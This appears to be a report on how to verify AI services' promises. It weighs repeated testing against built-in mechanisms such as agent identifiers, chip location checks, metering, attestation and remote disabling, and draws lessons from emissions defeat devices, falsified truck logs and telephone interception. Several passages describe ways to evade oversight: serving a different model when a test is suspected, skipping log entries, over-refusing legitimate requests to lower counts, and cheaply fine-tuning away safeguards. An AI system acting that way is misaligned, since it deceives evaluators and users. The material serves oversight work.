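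An identifier doesn't show that an action was harmless. Steps that are each permitted can together leak data, and a thief can use a stolen credential. An agent that uses a website through a person's own login may look just like that person, and someone who runs an agent on a home computer may not give it an identifier.

The chain also ends at a customer account, which may be in a false name. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates identity checks on cloud customers as technically straightforward for one provider, but notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several others.

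To test identifiers, the evaluator has a chain of three agents contact a server the evaluator controls and checks that the server receives a record of all three. The evaluator then tries to remove the middle agent from the record, raise the spending limit, reuse an expired credential and have one agent present another's credential. The server should reject all four attempts.

Permanent identifiers would let websites track a person's agents from one site to the next. The service could avoid this by issuing a new identifier for each task and linking the identifiers only when an investigator has legal authority to ask. Outsiders would then have to trust the company to record the links accurately.

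### Chip-level mechanisms

The mechanisms described so far run in software that the company controls. Mechanisms built into chips could be harder for the company to bypass, but most are much less developed. Ansari reviewed the literature in April 2026 and rated each of 20 hardware-related mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

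Monitoring came out as the closest to ready. Cloud companies already have billing records and electricity readings, and location checks need engineering but no new science. The exception is metering the computing itself, which still needs research, as do proof of training and hardware off-switches.

**Location checks.** A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a built-in key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

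maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, which rules out very little. Someone cheating can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key and putting it in a computer near the server.

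Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence service helps operators monitor its chips. A program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud but cannot change the server's settings. The service can check daily that a chip is genuine and that its configuration has not been tampered with, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the older Hopper generation. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the timing of messages to Nvidia's servers can indicate which country a chip is in.

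Location has little to do with the example service's requirements. Knowing where a chip is doesn't show which model is running or, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, who is using the chip remotely.

A **compute meter** would count the arithmetic operations a chip performs. Laws such as the EU AI Act set thresholds for training compute, but Ansari notes that regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures. Nvidia's H100 chips already have performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. A sturdier design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip.

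Even if a meter is accurate, someone must add up its readings across jobs to detect a large training run that has been split into smaller ones. One analysis that Ansari cites shows that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> each.

**Workload attestation** uses signed reports to show which model a service runs and, in principle, how a developer trained it. Without revealing the model, a developer could prove that it stayed below a compute threshold or left out a prohibited dataset. According to Ansari, the protected mode on then-current graphics chips did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which rules out attesting a whole leading-edge training run.

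In an alternative called proof of training, the developer regularly saves the weights and a record of the data used, and a verifier reruns some segments of training to check whether they produce the same weights. Researchers have yet to develop a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

With **remote disabling**, the chip needs a signed licence that expires unless an authority renews it. In one proposal, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This would be a last resort for requirement (d), because it would also stop every other job on the chip.

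A **flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG)** puts a second "guarantee processor" with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. It could combine location checks, metering, attestation and licensing. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect security compromises in early versions.

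The table summarises Ansari's ratings and cost figures and suggests a test for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Readiness, April 2026 | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | The chip maker and whoever runs the servers | Less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers | Check chips at known sites, then relay messages to try to fake a location |
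| Compute metering | Needs research | The chip maker and whoever adds up the counts | Less than 1 per cent of chip area in one design | Run a calculation of known size (multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 trillion operations) and compare the count |
| Workload attestation | Needs research for regulatory use | The chip maker | No firm estimate | Submit false training records and see whether the verifier rejects them |
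| Remote disabling | Needs research; politically speculative | Whoever can withhold a licence | Lost work if a renewal fails by mistake | Let licences expire on sample chips, then try old or copied licences |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | The makers of the guarantee processor and enclosure | Several years of work for high physical security; effect on speed unknown | Buy chips at random and pay specialists to break into them |

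How hard those specialists should try depends on who might cheat. Ansari expects commercial companies mainly to attack firmware and licence checks. Well-funded criminal groups could extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or cause errors by disturbing its voltage. A government laboratory could rewire individual chips with an ion beam, but hardly thousands of them, so a backdoor planted at the factory is a greater danger.

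Ansari accepts imperfect protection, provided that cheating costs companies and criminal groups more than complying and that tampering by a government leaves traces an inspector can find. An evaluator can test the first condition by recording how much time and money a successful attack took.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require one of these mechanisms. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. At the time of the report, Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one looks likely to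 pass.

The proposal has become more flexible over time. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*, a machine-generated summary, describes an early version that would have made location verification compulsory before export. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's sponsor offered to the House in June, would accept location checks by reply time, on-site audits, or signed statements from a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for. The final rule would be due within a year of enactment, and the Commerce Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

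Huizenga's text doesn't direct the Secretary to require kill switches, location-based locks or physical changes to chips for location checks, and its rules don't apply to chips in the United States. If the final law is similar, it will help officials look for smuggled chips but do almost nothing for the example service's customers, who need to know about models, logs and agents.

### Objections to mechanisms in chips

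**They create new ways to attack a chip.** A processor that can read all of a chip's traffic or shut the chip down is a valuable target, and one design flaw could affect a whole generation of chips. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can look for flaws. This helps, but it doesn't rule out a manufacturing fault. The risk is much lower for a program that can only read and report than for a mechanism that can switch chips off, which is a strong reason to start with reporting.

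**Whoever controls these mechanisms could misuse them.** If one government could disable chips around the world, it could threaten other countries' hospitals and banks as well as their AI companies. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely. Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, and large AI companies could try to use licensing to keep out smaller rivals.

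One safeguard is to divide the power to disable a chip, so that using it requires approval from most or all of a group of governments. No prototype exists, and the designers would have to decide what happens when one government doesn't answer. A simpler safeguard is to build chips that can only prove facts about their use, and to leave penalties to the courts. This removes the power to disable chips, which is the most dangerous one, but gives up the fastest form of enforcement.

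**Older chips won't have the feature.** One estimate in Ansari's review is that metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to include it. If work started now, metering would be widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, other countries are building their own chip industries, which could weaken the influence of the few manufacturers these rules depend on.

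Software location checks avoid much of the delay, because chips like the H100 already have the secure hardware these checks need. New chips might also be enough for rules about the largest training runs, if developers keep buying the latest generation. But training methods that need little communication between sites have already produced models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips across several continents, which makes it harder to see who is training what.

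Chip-level mechanisms are even harder to apply to small models, because people can run these on ordinary computers, far from any data centre. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. Gomes still favours chip-level mechanisms, because restricting access to models can push their use out of regulators' sight, but treats older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties as open problems.

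**Chip makers oppose built-in compliance mechanisms.** In December 2025, Nvidia presented its monitoring service as optional and stressed that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the optional service unlikely to deter smuggling, since an operator could decline to install it.

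Political pressure has since changed Nvidia's position on location. In November 2026, Nvidia made its location-monitoring service a condition for new cloud partners in South-East Asia. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that on 30 November the company extended the condition to all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, and that the service covered more than 100,000 chips. This makes it hard to argue that location monitoring is infeasible. It is weaker evidence on the feasibility of remote disabling, which Nvidia still doesn't offer.

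It is also unclear how well the new policy will work. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has announced physical inspections after delivery but no penalties for operators that refuse to comply. Inspections can also fail, and according to Exame, American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

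An outside test should start from Nvidia's sales records, because smuggled chips are unlikely to be enrolled in the service. The evaluator could draw 300 serial numbers at random from chips sold abroad, ask each buyer to have the chip sign a fresh random number, and visit a sample of the sites to confirm the results. The share of chips that nobody can locate would be a better measure of the policy than the number enrolled.

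## What happened when other industries built the check into the product

Governments required built-in checks in cars, trucks and telephone networks long before anyone proposed them for AI systems. Those checks have been in ordinary use for years, sometimes by people with good reasons to defeat them. Most mechanisms proposed for AI have no such record.

### Vehicle emissions

Regulators traditionally approved a car model after a laboratory test. The car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Cars also carry on-board diagnostics, a built-in monitor that checks the emissions equipment and stores a fault code when a part fails. A mechanic or inspector can read the codes with a scanner.

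The fixed pattern makes results comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. As Ferrara explains, defeat devices in cars typically detect a dynamometer run by its steering and timing patterns, since the wheels turn but nobody steers. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the test and changed the engine's settings to reduce emissions, which were far higher on the road.

CAFEE, the engine research centre at West Virginia University, ran the tests that exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid for them because it wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), according to CAFEE's timeline (2019). The centre tested diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter.

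For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also had two of the cars tested in a state laboratory.

| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the official laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
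| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road, where it was about 10 times the limit | Not tested |

The 2014 report didn't name the manufacturers. West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) linked the two worst results to Volkswagen.

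Thompson and colleagues had ruled out some innocent explanations. Engines usually emit more NOx when they start cold, but the road tests began with warm engines. The cars had covered fewer than 15,000 miles, so worn-out parts were unlikely. A scanner had found no fault codes in any of the three cars before the tests. On-board diagnostics look for equipment that isn't working as the manufacturer designed it, so they didn't flag the Volkswagens, where the design was the problem.

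Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. An outside test that used only those stretches would have passed it. The choice of route affected the result, just as the choice of requests affects a test of requirement (a) of the example service.

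A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove cheating, and Thompson and colleagues didn't claim it did. They warned against generalising from three cars, and suspected that part of car A's excess came from periods when its soot filter was cleaning itself. The confession came more than two years after the tests. According to CAFEE's timeline, the tests ran from March to May 2013, the report came out in May 2014, notice of a voluntary recall followed that December, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator on 3 September 2015. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the company admitted it only once regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The university could measure the exhaust but had no power to demand that explanation.

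European officials were already working on a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European ones, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Nearly all the suppliers of the European data belonged to a group helping the European Commission add real driving to the approval process. From September 2017, new car models in the EU had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The first version still allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, so it only narrowed the gap between road and laboratory emissions.

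The EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it might also test their cars under other driving conditions. Even so, CAFEE's Daniel Carder said in an article by West Virginia University (2017) that the United States had no standards for testing emissions from cars and other light vehicles in use. In on-road tests described in the same article, NOx emissions averaged 3 to 20 times the government limits.

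Cars are easier to check than AI services in two ways. An outsider can measure exhaust without the manufacturer's help, but the evaluator of the example service needs the company's log to draw a fair sample of requests. The excess emissions were also so large that testing three cars revealed them. A service that gives prohibited help in 2 of every 10,000 requests also breaks its limit, but nobody would notice from a handful of trials.

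On-board diagnostics remain useful for finding broken parts, which the manufacturer and the owner usually want to know about. They failed here because the company that designed the monitor benefited from the excess emissions. If a company stands to gain from a breach, its own monitor can't replace an outside measurement of the product in ordinary use. The example service's stored answers to customers would therefore still need outside grading, even if the company installed an excellent internal monitor.

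### Truck drivers' hours

American truck drivers may generally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, most drivers who kept such logs had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

In its 2015 rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking firms, anticipated several ways to misuse the devices. The rule allowed drivers and their employers to make limited edits but was meant to prevent anyone from changing the original record. It also prohibited employers from using the devices to push tired drivers into breaking the rules.

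The device also can't detect whether the driver of a parked truck is asleep or loading cargo. Trucking firms therefore still had to keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's working day, such as dispatch records and receipts. Like the second record that the evaluator needs for requirement (c), the receipts come from a different source than the log and can contradict it.

FMCSA estimated the yearly costs and benefits in advance, in 2013 dollars and with a 7 per cent discount rate:

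| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| New logging devices | 1,032 |
| Obeying the limits on hours more strictly | 790 |
| Training, equipment and replacement devices | about 14 |
| **Total costs** | **1,836** |
| Less paperwork | 2,438 |
| Fewer crashes | 572 |
| **Total benefits** | **3,010** |

FMCSA expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, but the safety benefits came to less than a third of the costs. On these figures, the mandate was worthwhile only because it would save paperwork. FMCSA also considered extending it to drivers who didn't have to keep detailed logs, which would have added $444 million in costs and only $114 million in benefits.

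Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, examined what actually happened. According to University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, they used records of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight large trucking firms that had installed the devices years earlier served as a control group. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

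effect of the mandate = change at small firms − change at large firms

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as bad weather, cancels out.

Compliance with the limits on hours clearly improved. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' MHL News article on an earlier version of the work, gives figures for independent owner-operators, who typically drive their own truck. Inspectors found an intentional violation of the hours rules in 10.6 per cent of inspections before the mandate, 8.0 per cent when it began and 6.0 per cent after strict enforcement started in April 2018. In the published study, firms with one truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations.

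Unsafe driving increased over the same period. Owner-operators' violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose from an average of 248 a week to 356, or about 43 per cent. At large firms they rose 6.5 per cent. The published estimate of a 26 per cent rise for one-truck firms is a better guide than the raw counts.

This is probably because most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. If the device stops a driver from working an extra hour, driving faster can recover some of the lost pay. When people who are watched more closely in one respect break other rules instead, criminologists call it *offence displacement*.

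The evidence on crashes is less clear. Owner-operators had 11.6 per cent more accidents a week than in the same period of 2017, while large firms had slightly fewer. Part of that increase could reflect more small firms or more freight, but after allowing for both, the researchers still concluded that crashes at small firms had not fallen relative to large ones and may have risen. The University of Arkansas headline, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, is more definite than that conclusion. The data end less than nine months after the mandate began, so drivers may have adjusted since. Recorded driving violations also depend partly on what the police choose to look for.

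The study is good evidence that compliance rose, fairly good evidence that some drivers took more risks, and weak evidence that the roads became more dangerous. It does not support the forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes a year. The mandate may also have exposed faults in the hours rules that matter less when drivers can ignore the rules. Small firms lose more of the working day waiting for trucks to be loaded, and the researchers suggested giving these firms more flexibility.

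The same thing could happen to the example service. If customers judge the company only by its number of confirmed cases of prohibited help, the company could lower that number by refusing thousands of legitimate requests. The log might record all of these refusals, but nobody would notice the problem unless the evaluator counted them too.

Many of the logging devices have turned out to be fake or faulty. FreightWaves' *67 ELDs revoked since January. 2 more just made the list* (2026) reports that the American register contained about 1,050 devices in May 2026. Manufacturers had certified all of them by filling in a form, and FMCSA had not tested whether the claims were true. Canada requires certification by a third party.

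In November 2026, FMCSA removed 121 devices from the register, and manufacturers withdrew another 12. That is about an eighth of the number registered in May. Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown* describes the fraud that investigators found. Drivers still on the road could phone a support line and have someone erase driving time and invent rest periods. Some suppliers uploaded false logs during roadside inspections.

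Other logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour. If a driver covers 650 miles in ten hours and someone deletes five of those hours without changing the distance, the log shows an average of 130 miles an hour. An inspector can catch this kind of fraud by dividing the distance by the time, though a more careful forger would change both.

FMCSA didn't give its reasons for removing each device, so some may have been faulty rather than fraudulent. It reinstated one within a week without explaining what had been wrong or what the supplier had done about it (Land Line, 2026, *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list*). The agency had already tightened its vetting in December 2025 but did not require outside certification (Lockridge, 2025, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*). It may now end self-certification.

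The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main association, wants to go further. According to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, the group has called for independent certification, repeated reviews of certified devices, and automatic checks for impossible distances and out-of-sequence file numbers. Honest firms have a commercial reason to support these measures, since competitors who falsify their logs can promise faster deliveries.

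The trucking devices helped where they recorded the regulated behaviour accurately and inspectors checked the records. They helped much less where a supplier could sell a way to falsify the records. The same problem could arise when an AI company buys a tamper-evident log from a vendor, because the vendor's customer is the company, not the people who rely on the log. Whoever certifies the log should therefore repeat the tests with planted actions after each major update, without telling the vendor when.

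### Telephone interception

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American telephone companies to build interception into their networks. When police have a court order or other legal authority, the company must be able to isolate one customer's calls and call data and deliver them. Congress passed the law because it feared that digital networks would make wiretaps impossible.

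Adding the mechanism to existing networks was slow and expensive, and the public paid much of the initial cost. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse companies for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. Companies generally had to pay for the capability in newer equipment themselves. The law gave them four years to comply, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, later extended the main deadline to June 2000. In 2005 the FCC applied the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

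As a safeguard, the law requires legal authority for an interception on a company's premises, and one of the company's own employees has to activate it. This makes it harder for police to listen without permission, but it does little to stop an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies and might have had access for months to systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. The Chinese government denied involvement.

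American officials confirmed part of this account the following month. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, said in a joint statement that hackers affiliated with China had:

- stolen customers' call records from several companies;
- compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics;
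- copied some information that was subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders.

In December, a White House official put the number of American companies affected at nine.

The joint statement didn't say that the hackers had entered through the interception systems or used them to listen to calls, so the case doesn't prove that CALEA caused the intrusion. Telephone companies keep call records for billing, so hackers could have stolen those records even without the law. The third confirmed item is the most closely connected with interception. Even a list of the numbers under surveillance would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it could show which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

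It also remained unclear who had to protect these networks. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. Under new leadership, it withdrew that ruling in November 2025.

CALEA differs from most of the mechanisms proposed for AI because its purpose is to give the authorities the contents of private conversations. A signed report of which model is running reveals far less. The closest parallel in the example service is the gateway that logs agents' actions, since it would hold the passwords to customers' email and files. An attacker who took over the gateway could read and act on every customer's email and files, whereas breaking into one customer's account would expose only that customer.

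This qualifies the advice to start with chip mechanisms that only report, because a reporting system that gathers enough sensitive information in one place can still be worth attacking. The company can limit the damage by encrypting each customer's passwords and log entries with a separate key, and by deleting contents it isn't required to keep. Before asking for such a gateway, an evaluator should find out who will pay to defend it and who will be liable if someone breaks in.

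## Deciding between repeated evaluation and built-in mechanisms

An evaluator whose contract with the example company is up for renewal can spend next year's budget on another round of trials or on persuading the company, its customers or a legislature to adopt a built-in mechanism. Comparing the costs makes sense only if both a test and a mechanism could show whether the system meets the requirement. The evaluator should therefore ask first whether any affordable test could show this, and then whether any mechanism could.

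### Can an affordable test settle it?

A test can determine whether a system meets a requirement if one possible result would justify a pass and another a failure. Random trials can do this for requirement (a), for about $30,000 to $1.3 million per release.

Repeated evaluation can't verify (c), the promise to log every agent action, because a company with something to hide could log everything the evaluator's accounts do and skip entries for other accounts. Even if the company logged all accounts the same way, the evaluator would need a large test. At 12,000 requests a day and 50 actions per request, the service's agents take about 600,000 actions a day. To be 95 per cent sure that the log misses fewer than one of them a day, the evaluator would have to plant about 1.8 million actions and find every one in the log. At one cent per action, that would cost only $18,000.

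Requirement (b) has the same weakness, because a dishonest company can send suspected tests to the approved model and all other requests to a cheaper one.

An evaluator can calculate the expected number of times a suspected failure will appear in testing by multiplying the number of trials by the share of test inputs that would trigger it. Srivastava shows that if this expected number is around 1 or below, then in the worst case no analysis of the outputs can reliably estimate the risk in real use. If a company treats the evaluator's accounts differently so that the failure never appears on them, the expected number is zero however many trials the evaluator runs.

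In such cases the evaluator needs a built-in mechanism, because another year of trials would not produce a verdict, regardless of budget. If the mechanism is too expensive to build, the company should withdraw the promise so that customers don't assume someone has checked it.

Frequent changes to a system can also make testing impractical. Marino and Lane argue that modern AI systems change so often that human assessments are out of date almost as soon as they are finished, and that only software running throughout a system's life can keep it compliant. They also cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost, and as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Their argument is strong for facts that software can check directly, such as which version is running, but weaker for behaviour, because the software would still have to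 run trials and grade them, with the same errors as a model judge.

### Can a mechanism settle it?

No existing or proposed built-in mechanism can establish whether an AI system's behaviour is harmful. A log records that an agent sent a message, and attestation identifies the weights that produced it, but neither shows whether the message gave usable help with a prohibited activity. A filter could block some of the messages that do, but trials are still needed to measure how many it misses.

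A monitor inside the model doesn't avoid the problem either. Srivastava calculates how many samples of real use would be enough for an evaluator with a probe that detects when the model has switched to unsafe behaviour:

samples = 18 × ln(12/η) / (γ² × e²)

Here, e is the error the evaluator will tolerate, η is the chance of exceeding it, and γ measures the quality of the probe, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both safe and unsafe inputs has a γ of 0.8. With e at 1 in 10,000 and η at 5 per cent, the formula gives about 15 billion samples, or about 3,500 years of the example service's traffic. A tighter calculation would give a smaller number, but grading 29,956 trials is clearly better.

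The two answers together determine what to do:

| | A mechanism could settle it | No mechanism could |
|---|---|---|
| **An affordable test can settle it** | Compare costs | Keep testing |
| **No affordable test can** | Argue for the mechanism | Narrow the claim or restrict the use, and support research |

Claims about hidden aims belong in the bottom right cell for now. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four issues its team will examine at OpenAI, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls. No test or mechanism can yet settle the question, though the team may well find evidence that changes people's minds.

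### Comparing the costs

If both a test and a mechanism could settle the requirement, arguing for the mechanism is worth the money when:

p × [(N − T) × (E − E′ − M + H) − B] > A

The example figures below are invented, and the money is in millions of dollars.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the campaign brings about adoption that would not otherwise happen | 0.3 |
| N | Number of years to consider, starting today | 10 |
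| T | Years until the mechanism works on the live service | 3 |
| E | Yearly cost of evaluation now | 3 |
| E′ | Yearly cost of the evaluation still needed afterwards | 0.8 |
| M | Yearly cost of running the mechanism | 1 |
| H | Yearly harm avoided, minus any harm the mechanism causes | 0 |
| B | One-off cost of building it | 2 |
| A | Cost of the campaign | 1 |

Once the mechanism works, it saves 3 − 0.8 − 1 = $1.2 million a year. Over seven years that comes to $8.4 million, or $6.4 million after the cost of building it. The campaign has a 30 per cent chance of securing the mechanism, so the left side of the formula is 0.3 × 6.4 = 1.92, and the campaign's expected value is nearly twice its cost.

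Nobody can estimate p with much precision, so it helps to calculate the value at which the campaign would break even. Here that is 1/6.4, or about 16 per cent. People who can't say whether the chance of success is 25 or 35 per cent may still agree that it is above 16 per cent.

Only the campaign's effect on the chance of adoption counts towards p. If the mechanism has a 20 per cent chance of adoption anyway and the campaign would raise this to 30 per cent, then p is 0.1, the left side is 0.64, and the money is better spent elsewhere. A new campaign for chip location checks in December 2026, when the Chip Security Act was already on its way into the defence bill, would have raised the chance of adoption only slightly.

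Delay matters just as much. If the mechanism takes six years to work instead of three, the left side falls to 0.84 and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The break-even delay is about five and a half years. Compute meters in chips would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and spread, according to the estimate that Ansari cites. With the other figures unchanged, the left side would be 1.02 at 5.5 years and 0.12 at 8 years, so a campaign for them would be barely worthwhile at best.

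The formula also treats a dollar saved in ten years as equal to a dollar spent today. The American trucking regulator used a discount rate of 7 per cent a year when it assessed electronic logging devices. At that rate, with the building cost paid at the start and savings counted at the end of each year, the example's 1.92 falls to about 0.98, so the savings no longer quite cover the cost of the campaign. Because discounting can change the conclusion, anyone presenting such a case should show the result with and without it.

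**Harm can reverse the decision in either direction.** With the six-year delay, the campaign is narrowly not worthwhile. But if the mechanism would prevent an incident costing customers $10 million once every fifty years on average, H is 0.2, the left side rises to 1.08, and the campaign becomes worthwhile.

Suppose the delay is again three years, but the mechanism is a gateway that holds customers' passwords and adds a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million breach. Then H is −0.5, the left side falls to 0.87, and the campaign isn't worthwhile. The break-in at American telephone companies is a reason to take this risk seriously. There is also reason to keep positive estimates of H modest, since the later study didn't support the regulator's forecast that truck logging devices would reduce crashes.

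### Whose money counts

The formula adds up costs and benefits for everyone, so an evaluator that looks only at its own budget can reach a different answer with the same figures.

If the evaluator pays for its own tests and the company pays to build and run the mechanism, the evaluator ignores B and M and expects to save 0.3 × 7 × 2.2, or $4.62 million. Even with a six-year delay it expects to save $2.64 million, so it would spend $1 million on a campaign from which society can expect to gain only $840,000.

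If the company pays the evaluator for each test, though, the evaluator has a financial incentive not to argue for a built-in mechanism, because a successful one would cost it up to $2.2 million a year in fees. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a firm in that position is unlikely to lead a campaign to make its own work unnecessary.

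Small non-profits have a third problem, which is that a campaign for built-in mechanisms can cost one group more than it saves that group. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes assessors' funding as brittle and many of the organisations as small. A group that pays for a tenth of the yearly testing would expect to save about $460,000 from a campaign that costs it $1 million, so it would sensibly not campaign, even though society would gain. If ten such groups shared the cost, each would pay $100,000 and expect to save more than it spent.

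The calculation for society as a whole also includes other companies. If twenty similar services would adopt the same mechanism, the expected value rises from $1.92 million to $38.4 million, while the campaign may cost little more. An industry-wide rule is harder to win than one company's agreement, but if the campaign still cost $1 million, p would need to exceed only 0.8 per cent. This is the main reason to take a proposal to a legislature or standards body instead of negotiating it contract by contract.

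### The case for deeper evaluation

Many evaluators would rather spend the money on greater access to the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. On this view, repeated evaluation fails because evaluators arrive too late and see too little, and a log or a signed report from a chip would not fix that.

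Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and has work laptops, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. An embedded team of six working full time would cost about $1.2 million a year at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, which is well within the example's E.

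However, outsiders have to take the team's word for much of what it saw. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

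Attestation, by contrast, lets anyone check a signed report without learning the company's secrets, but the report covers only one narrow fact. A signed report could not have replaced METR's judgement about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The two approaches mostly serve different purposes, though they compete for funding.

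Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This is sensible, but the arrangement remains voluntary.

### Graded audits

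Brundage and colleagues want each audit to be graded by how much readers must trust the company to accept its conclusion. The table summarises their four AI Assurance Levels. The cost estimates and forecasts date from January 2026. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on early investment.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost | Possible date |
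|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, mostly through an interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2 | Spend months with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
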